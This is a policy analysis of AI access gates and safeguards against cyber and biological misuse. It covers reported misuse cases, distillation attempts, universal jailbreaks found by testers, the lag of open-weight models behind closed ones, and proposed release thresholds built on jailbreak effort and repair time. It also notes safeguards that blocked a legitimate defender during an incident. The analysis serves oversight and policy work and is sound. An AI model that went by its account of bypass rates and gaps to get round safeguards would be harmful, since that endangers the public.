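The chikungunya case shows how the layers of safeguards depend on one another. The classifier stopped the request and gave the analysts their lead. If a universal jailbreak had gotten the request past the classifier, Anthropic might never have investigated.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. That number would rise if misuse increased or if Anthropic got better at detecting it.

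### No recorded attack through a gated model

In its September report, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were capable enough for serious crime. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Attackers who can do this with these models have less need to jailbreak the most capable one.

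The only recorded misuse of Fable was an attempt at distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills this way, but Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results so much that it gave up. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

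This is the best direct evidence that the safeguards on a formerly gated class of model deterred a capable and well-funded adversary. It is also an example of displacement, because Zhipu lost access to Fable's abilities but still got much of what it wanted from a competitor.

Anthropic also reported that a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model before its release. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview in April got in much more easily, through a contractor. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which suggests that restricting access kept these models away from the networks of fake accounts that distillers relied on.

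The lack of recorded attacks through Fable 5 is real evidence, but the model was public for only about nine weeks of the period Anthropic's report covers. Even if Anthropic noticed every attack, finding none in nine weeks is compatible with a true rate of up to about one every three weeks. If it noticed only half, the rate could be as high as one every 11 days.

Anthropic could detect misuse of Fable 5 more easily than misuse of its earlier models because it keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days. The chikungunya platform had hidden its users' requests by routing them through a service that stored no data. But a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also go unnoticed in the stored traffic unless analysts have another reason to look. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its best model appears safe, and outsiders can't check the claim. The record makes frequent, large-scale abuse of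 Fable 5 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few careful attackers.

There is less recorded evidence of misuse for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though UK AISI found its safeguards easier to bypass. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made a similar statement about Sol. Several OpenAI reports from this period, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October, concern propaganda. Writing propaganda doesn't require the hacking skill that OpenAI had gated, so these reports provide little evidence about whether the gate or the safeguards worked.

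The closest OpenAI case is a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. That was just before Sol's public release, so the campaign probably started on an older model. The operators got past a protection, but they appear to have wanted to copy the model rather than attack anyone with it.

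In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Google's summary of the case doesn't connect the exploit to a gated model. By September, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, described attackers moving from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents run parts of an attack. This trend doesn't show which models the attackers used or whether they had to jailbreak them.

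### What a developer can't see

A developer sees only the use of its own models, but many attackers also use other models. The chikungunya platform automatically sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. A network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short replies. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a model on a private network while also using Claude.

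A company's own misuse records can make its safeguards look more effective at preventing harm than they are. If Claude refuses a request and another model answers it, Anthropic records a success. The other company may record nothing, because it failed to recognise the request as harmful. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, there may be no provider to keep a record.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic described its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so we can't use them to estimate how common each method is. Such a selection might omit a simple fraud that worked many times and include an unusual one that failed.

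Misuse can also be hard to define. Anthropic included five biology cases but did not claim that the scientists intended harm. In one, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block this because the research was meant to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make the virus more dangerous.

### Why exploitation rates don't measure a gate

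Public records of software flaws avoid some of these problems because they cover attacks made with any tool. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the number of flaws catalogued in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws, roughly the same share as before.

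The number of exploited flaws matters more to victims than the share exploited, and that number can double while the share stays the same. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, they exploit 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000.

The exploitation rate for recent flaws is also likely to rise. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the flaws published in the autumn had not yet been public for 80 days. When the number of new flaws is growing this quickly, counting the exploited ones too early makes the rate look too low.

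VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). With so few cases, the underlying rate could be between about 0.8% and 2.2%.

This figure covers flaws that people found with AI and published, usually so that someone would fix them, and doesn't measure how often attackers use AI. The 14 would include a case where an attacker exploited an AI-discovered flaw by hand, but not one where an attacker used a jailbroken model to exploit a flaw that a human had found.

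Google's count shows a clearer increase. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report for The Record, gives 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google for growth of almost 100%, evidently based on a different comparison. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in six months, so the total depends heavily on what each organisation includes.

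Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws rather than to more new zero-days. It thinks they may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which can reveal the flaw the patch fixed. An access gate on the strongest model would do little to prevent this, because Mythos 5's big advantage over Opus 4.8 was in writing complete exploits, not in reproducing known flaws.

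Researchers cannot measure a gate's effect from catalogues of exploited flaws, because these do not record which model each attacker used or how many attacks would have happened without the gate. If the exploitation rate had fallen after April, the cause might have been Glasswing's patches, a surge in minor flaws that nobody wanted to exploit, or something unrelated to AI.

### Whether monitoring and bans limited the harm

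Monitoring and bans ended some operations early. Anthropic removed the account that supplied articles to about 70 fake news sites before they had built a real audience. In the spying campaign it detected in September 2025, bans cut off the attackers' access to the agent that had been doing most of their work, and warnings gave victims a chance to remove the intruders.

Bans did much less to stop fast attacks. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviews suspicious accounts the next day would be too late to protect that victim, though it could still protect later ones. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, which gave it time to attack several other organisations before it lost access.

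Bans also had limited effect on determined users. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the bans in May, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used for distillation, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. By the time Anthropic banned the missile group in Yemen, the group had built simulation software that no longer needed Claude.

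The bird flu case gives mixed support to OpenAI's argument that bans can interrupt long biology projects. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, so monitoring didn't stop the project quickly. The classifiers that acted on each request did more to limit the help than the monitoring meant to back them up. They blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher had to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which mostly helped with data analysis, planning and editing.

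That is a reason to worry about universal jailbreaks, even though no recorded attack has used one on a gated model. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the same researcher several weeks with a far more capable assistant. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help, because a classifier can't reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone with worse intentions.

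## How much time a gate buys

An access gate stops protecting people once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A developer can't stop others from catching up, so it makes sense to treat a gate as a delay and ask how many days it lasts and what defenders can do in that time. The delay ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches the gated one, because anyone can run an open-weight model.

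### Why open-weight models set the limit

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June because it had never published the model's files. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes them permanently loses this option, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies that nobody monitors.

When open-weight models do refuse, it hardly slows testers down. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's team just asked again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but government testers also found that the safeguards of another Chinese model,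 Kimi K3, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attack run in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How UK AISI measured the lag

In July 2026 UK AISI matched the best open-weight models with older closed models of similar hacking skill and measured the lag between their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that take ten years' experience in security. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish.

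| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |

This is the basis for AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

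The table leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading model for hacking even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test, so the estimate really describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. That is the right model for judging a gate, since attackers can choose the best one.

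The range of 4 to 7 months is the spread between two kinds of test, not a statistical margin of error. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI gives the attack simulations less weight because it has fewer of them, and it couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag is probably slightly shorter. The study doesn't cover biology.

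In a separate assessment finished on 8 July, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skill matched that of Opus 4.6. This makes the four-month figure more believable, at least for GLM-5.2.

It is less clear that open-weight models are catching up in general. The research institute Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months in overall capability since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The narrowing that AISI saw may be specific to hacking. Developers can train that skill directly, as Zhipu did by having GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

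### Newer estimates

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight developers would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight developers repeated it within five months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first, on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still far behind the leading American models. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading models averaged step 28.5. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

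Whether it has caught up depends on the success rate we require. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry against many poorly protected networks, but a spy with a single well-defended target would need a higher rate.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. It was about four to six months behind the best closed models if we count from one release to the next, as AISI does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a lag of six to seven months, but Epoch counted back from October, when it published the comparison, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag has grown. Counting between releases is the better measure for a gate, because attackers can use an open-weight model from the day its files appear. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March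 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the index scores rest on only a few tests.

The latest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new attack simulations, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and anyone could download it from November, five months after the Mythos 5 release. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

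The lag also depends on open-weight developers' choices. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. This was also an access gate, but Zhipu could not withdraw access once it had released the files. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the files. If AISI tested a version trained this way, the model still had a great deal of hacking skill after the cut.

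### The arithmetic of a delay

Four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. A 13-day preview, like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, covers 6% to 11% of that period, counting from the day the first partners get the model. Google's preview of Gemini 4 Argon also lasted 13 days, from its release to partners on 30 September to its public release on 13 October. A 60-day gate would cover 29% to 50% of the same period.

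These percentages can mislead because the same gate covers a larger share of a shorter lag. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, a 60-day gate would have covered only 20% to 33%, but an open-weight equivalent would have arrived 120 to 240 days after the gate opened, compared with 60 to 150 days now.

What happens in the remaining days depends on the safeguards and on competitors. The effective delay for a given group of attackers is the shortest of three periods:

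- the length of the gate plus the time the safeguards hold after it opens;
- the time until a rival releases a comparable model that those attackers can use;
- the time until a comparable open-weight model appears.

Here are some examples, assuming that the open-weight equivalent arrives after 150 days.

| Gate | Safeguards after it opens | Usable rival model | Effective delay | Share of the 150 days |
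|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | Hold throughout | None | 150 days | 100% |
| 13 days | Jailbroken after 30 days | None | 43 days | 29% |
| 13 days | Jailbroken on release day | None | 13 days | 9% |
| 60 days | Jailbroken on release day | None | 60 days | 40% |
| 60 days | Hold throughout | From day 17 | 17 days | 11% |

In the first example the gate adds no delay, because the safeguards would have held for 150 days without it. In the third and fourth, the gate provides all of the delay. A gate is therefore most useful to a developer that doesn't trust its safeguards, which was Anthropic's position in April. A gate can also help indirectly, by giving the developer time to improve its safeguards. If a jailbreak would have worked on release day, but 13 days of testing improve the safeguards enough that finding one takes another 30 days, the delay rises from zero to 43 days.

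The calculation can overstate the effect of a jailbreak because it treats the jailbreak as permanent. The developer may block it within days, and a team that keeps its method secret doesn't help anyone else. The same model can therefore have an effective delay of 13 days for a few specialists and 150 days for everyone else.

GLM-5.3's files were due about 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced in April, though GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5, became downloadable 208 to 237 days after the announcement. The gate could therefore have delayed attackers by five to eight months. But GPT-5.5 went on public sale within 17 days of the announcement, so the delay was about a tenth as long for any attacker who could get past its safeguards.

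A gate may also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't distill a model without access to it. Nobody knows how many days this adds.

Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Each such advance sets defenders a new deadline, possibly while they are still working to meet the last one.

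### Adaptation buffers

The main argument for valuing a few months' delay is that defenders can use the time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. It pointed out that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

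The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gave the idea its current name in 2025. She starts from the fact that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of skill gets much cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. The most advanced models can be tracked by watching a few huge data centres, but stopping criminals from ever having a model that can attack a power grid would mean watching more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

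Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner concludes that permanent restriction would be both ineffective and invasive, but she doesn't think society should simply accept the danger. She calls the period before a dangerous skill becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see the skill coming, which may be well before any company has a model to restrict. There are two ways to lengthen this period. An access gate delays wide access for a limited time, while good capability testing lets people forecast the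 skill earlier and can be useful even if the model goes on sale the next day.

In cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the time to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Her suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in either field. Most of these measures would take years, so a 13-day or 60-day gate is too short for them. A gate is better suited to finding and fixing particular flaws.

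Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may be too hard. A lag of 4 to 7 months makes both worries more serious.

### What has to happen during the delay

The delay helps only if the people who can make repairs have access to the model. Glasswing met this condition well for Mozilla and poorly for the water and power companies that joined eight weeks in. Those without access can still prepare, for example by replacing old equipment and practising how to restore their systems, but only if someone tells them what the new models can do.

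The repairs must also reach users before attackers have a similar model. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox fixes before all users have the update, and this code reveals where the flaw was while some users are still exposed to it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

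While only vetted defenders have a model that can do this, publishing a fix a few weeks before shipping it is a modest risk, but it becomes dangerous once anyone can download such a model. Defenders should therefore use part of the delay to ship updates faster, as well as to find more flaws. A long list of fixes that are published but not yet shipped could leave users worse off when the open-weight model arrives.

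Finally, a gate buys time only if attackers lack a good enough substitute, which need not be as strong as the gated model. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. A gate on the strongest model does not stop attacks that last year's models are good enough to carry out.

### Whether the delay mattered

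In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that the delay was worth much. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's files in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks, but as a speeding up of existing trends rather than a new level of danger. By then, GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

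OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more worried, warning in August that open-weight models with such skills would probably make attacks considerably worse. The news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might be smaller than feared, citing Kimi K3's weak results. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 a few months later, which undermines that argument.

We would expect the quiet September that Lambert cites if the danger had been exaggerated, but also if the delay had worked. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, and large software companies had used that time to find and fix their worst flaws. September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in April without the delay, and one month is a short time to judge by.

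Lambert became less confident after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. He wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. That seems about right. The delay probably spared people some harm, but nobody has shown that it prevented a catastrophe.

### Who gains from early access

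One complaint is that gates favour companies that are already powerful. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among Glasswing's first partners and could secure their systems weeks before smaller competitors.

The usual defense of early access, that partners' repairs protect everyone, applies much better to large software suppliers than to large customers. A fix to Windows or Chrome reaches small businesses too, whereas a bank's repairs to its own systems mainly help the bank and its customers. Limiting partners to security work, as Anthropic did, also makes early access easier to justify, since they can't use the model to get ahead in their ordinary business.

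Smaller and foreign defenders have a stronger complaint. They face the same attackers, often with less money and older systems, and a short access list will nearly always leave them out. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Those safeguards were on public models rather than part of an access gate, but they had the same effect of denying a legitimate defender help during an emergency.

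Zhipu promotes GLM-5.3 as a defensive tool, offers to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model, and claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. Defenders do benefit, but attackers can download the same model, and Zhipu acknowledges that it can't control how people use it.

Trusted-access tiers are a better answer for most of these defenders, provided they can enrol before a break-in and foreign organisations are eligible. Some will still fail the checks or be based in a country that the developer or the US government excludes. For them, a shorter gate is the only real remedy, and its benefit has to be weighed against the extra time it gives attackers.

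Gates also postpone the testing that only wide use provides, because twenty partners won't try everything that millions of users will. Amazon's researchers found their bypass of Fable 5 within three days of its public release, although specialists had been attacking its safeguards for weeks. Ordinary users also reveal how often the classifiers block legitimate work, which a tester looking for jailbreaks may never notice.

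Small expert teams, though, have been better than the public at finding serious jailbreaks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, while almost five months of public use have produced no confirmed ones. Users may have found some and kept them secret, but that hasn't helped the developer fix them. A 13-day gate also delays what the developer learns from wide use by only 13 days. The objection matters more for a gate of several months, but the developer could address most of it by adding users in stages, starting with people who have no reason to avoid exposing the model's flaws.

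## Proposed conditions for release and checks afterwards

The decision to release a gated model can depend on its capabilities, on how well its safeguards work, or on both. A rule based only on capability would treat Fable 5 the same whether its classifiers were excellent or switched off. If the rule considered only safeguards, it could hold back a harmless model because someone had jailbroken it.

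For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the danger to the public depends on both its hacking skill and how easily it can be jailbroken. In July, Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but a jailbroken Fable 5 would probably have been more useful to a hacker. The US government's June executive order on AI covers only hacking skill, while the demand that the White House reportedly made of Anthropic later that month was only about jailbreaks.

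### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June, requires security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The decision doesn't depend on a model's skill in biology or the strength of its safeguards.

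Taking part is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. For Anthropic's June models the two dates were the same, because partners got Mythos 5 on the day the public got Fable 5. The order does not restrict the release of covered models, and by its own terms it cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

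A review under this order could therefore show that a model is dangerous without showing whether ordinary users can reach its dangerous capabilities. The order does more for defenders. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing was slow to reach such organisations. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches come first. If it works, maintainers such as curl's should get fewer invalid reports.

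The agencies had until 1 August to produce the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics were also secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials announced only that the framework was finished, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has a working benchmark or where it set the threshold.

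Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to score just under the threshold. But the government could publish its decision rules without the questions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the framework and most open-source developers haven't.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets and applies the threshold, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It also objects that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, and proposes that NIST publish them. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. These changes would take extra time and make the capability test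 more trustworthy, but they don't include a test of safeguards.

### Three bills and Amodei's plan

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

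| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
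| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Status | Revision of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest gate. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law, although a White House official insisted in July that companies need no permission to release a model. A statute would at least settle whether companies need permission and give them a procedure to follow.

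Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. The sponsors' outline also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would have covered the situation officials believed they faced with Fable 5 in June, when they used export controls instead.

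The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, so open-weight models could catch up with today's best closed models in less than half the time it would take for the tests to begin.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July version, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It included independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

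Neither the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, in announcing their outline, nor Hashim and colleagues mention requiring testers to try to jailbreak the version the public will use. A standard against unacceptable danger could include such a test, since danger depends partly on safeguards, but a regulator could also apply it using capability scores alone. Congress should settle this in the Act's text. Otherwise evaluators might report accurately on a model with its safeguards off and approve a product whose safeguards nobody outside the company had attacked.

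Anthropic's chief executive connects the two more directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. He proposes legislation built on five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- a speed limit on AI systems building their successors;
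- government and industry control over the pace of frontier development.

He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit applies to using AI to develop the next AI, so it isn't a waiting period before public release. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and it was coolly received outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. One reason for suspicion is that Anthropic could meet these rules more easily than a small competitor could. However, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. The administration has also gone beyond its June order by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

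None of the three bills is law. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

### The demand for no jailbreaks at all

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was offline, Park (2026) wrote in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* that the administration would not approve the model until Anthropic made it impossible to jailbreak. Park relied on a report in Wired and named no officials or experts. He also described Fable as not yet released, though the public had used it for three days, so his account calls for some caution.

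If officials did make this demand, they soon dropped it. They lifted the export controls five days later, although Anthropic's new classifier still let a few attempts through. In July they allowed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol, even though UK AISI had repeatedly jailbroken it.

No developer could have met the demand, because a model learns which requests to refuse from a limited set of examples, while users can word a request in practically unlimited ways. As CNAS explains, better training data makes the model more accurate at telling which requests to refuse, but no model generalises perfectly, so some harmful requests will always get through. Classifiers have the same problem because they learn in the same way.

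A developer also could not prove that it had succeeded. In January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks of one of its defences after 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours of attacks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 66,000. Attackers also invent new methods. UK AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking the following month, so the January tests could not have included it.

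If a capability is so dangerous that a single misuse would be a catastrophe, and society can't accept even one bypass, the developer should keep it behind a lasting access gate or leave it out of the model. A standard of zero bypasses seems right for such a capability, and it is simple and a developer can't negotiate it down. But it would discourage companies from inviting skilled testers, since any jailbreak the testers found would block the release.

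### A threshold based on effort, severity and repair

A workable threshold would ask how long a skilled team needs to find a serious jailbreak, how much harm the jailbreak would allow, and how quickly the developer can block it. Effort and repair time can be combined. Suppose attackers start looking for a new jailbreak each time the developer fixes the last one. The share of time during which they have a working jailbreak is then:

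exposure = repair time ÷ (search time + repair time)

The repair time includes the time the developer takes to notice the jailbreak. If a team needs 18 days to find a jailbreak and the developer needs two days to notice and fix it, the team has a working jailbreak 10% of the time. If the repair also takes 18 days, about as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted, that share rises to 50%. If the team needs only six hours, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, the share is 89% even with a two-day repair.

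These figures apply to a team with the testers' skill and access, so most attackers would do worse. But the formula assumes that the developer eventually learns of each jailbreak, and one that a criminal keeps secret could work for months.

The acceptable level of exposure depends on severity. For help that people can already get from other public models, 50% exposure may be fine. For a jailbreak that opens a much more dangerous capability, a regulator might want 10% or less. The regulator could require that a specialist team with grey-box access spend 20 days without finding a universal jailbreak that keeps working through long tasks. It could also require the developer to show that it can block a new one within two days. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could serve as a low-effort first test, so that specialists don't spend time on a model that known attacks can break.

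GPT-5.5 would have failed such a test in April, since UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak it and no other public model had comparable hacking skill. Sol would also have taken too little effort to jailbreak, though it is debatable how much its jailbreaks added to what attackers could already do. Fable 5 would have had to wait, because UK AISI was still making progress towards a jailbreak when Anthropic released it.

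A developer could also pass by making the model refuse nearly everything. The rule should therefore limit how many harmless requests the safeguards block, with separate limits for programmers, biologists and security professionals. An average over all users would hide the fact that a model is useless to one of these groups.

### One finding on four axes

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA, rather than the developer, assess each new jailbreak after release on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. These axes overlap with Anthropic's severity scale.

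Suppose a security firm reports a jailbreak three weeks after a model's public release. Here is how the firm's invented results would score.

| Axis | What it measures | Finding | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | How many kinds of request it works on | 40 of 50 cyber requests, none of 50 in biology | Middle: many requests in one domain |
| Depth | Whether it lasts beyond one answer | Lasts through six of ten long agentic tasks | High |
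| Unlocks | How dangerous the help is, compared with what people can already get | Working exploits for 12 of 20 flaws, against three of 20 with the best public alternative | High |
| Diffusion | How many people can get or reproduce it | Four specialists at the firm | Low |

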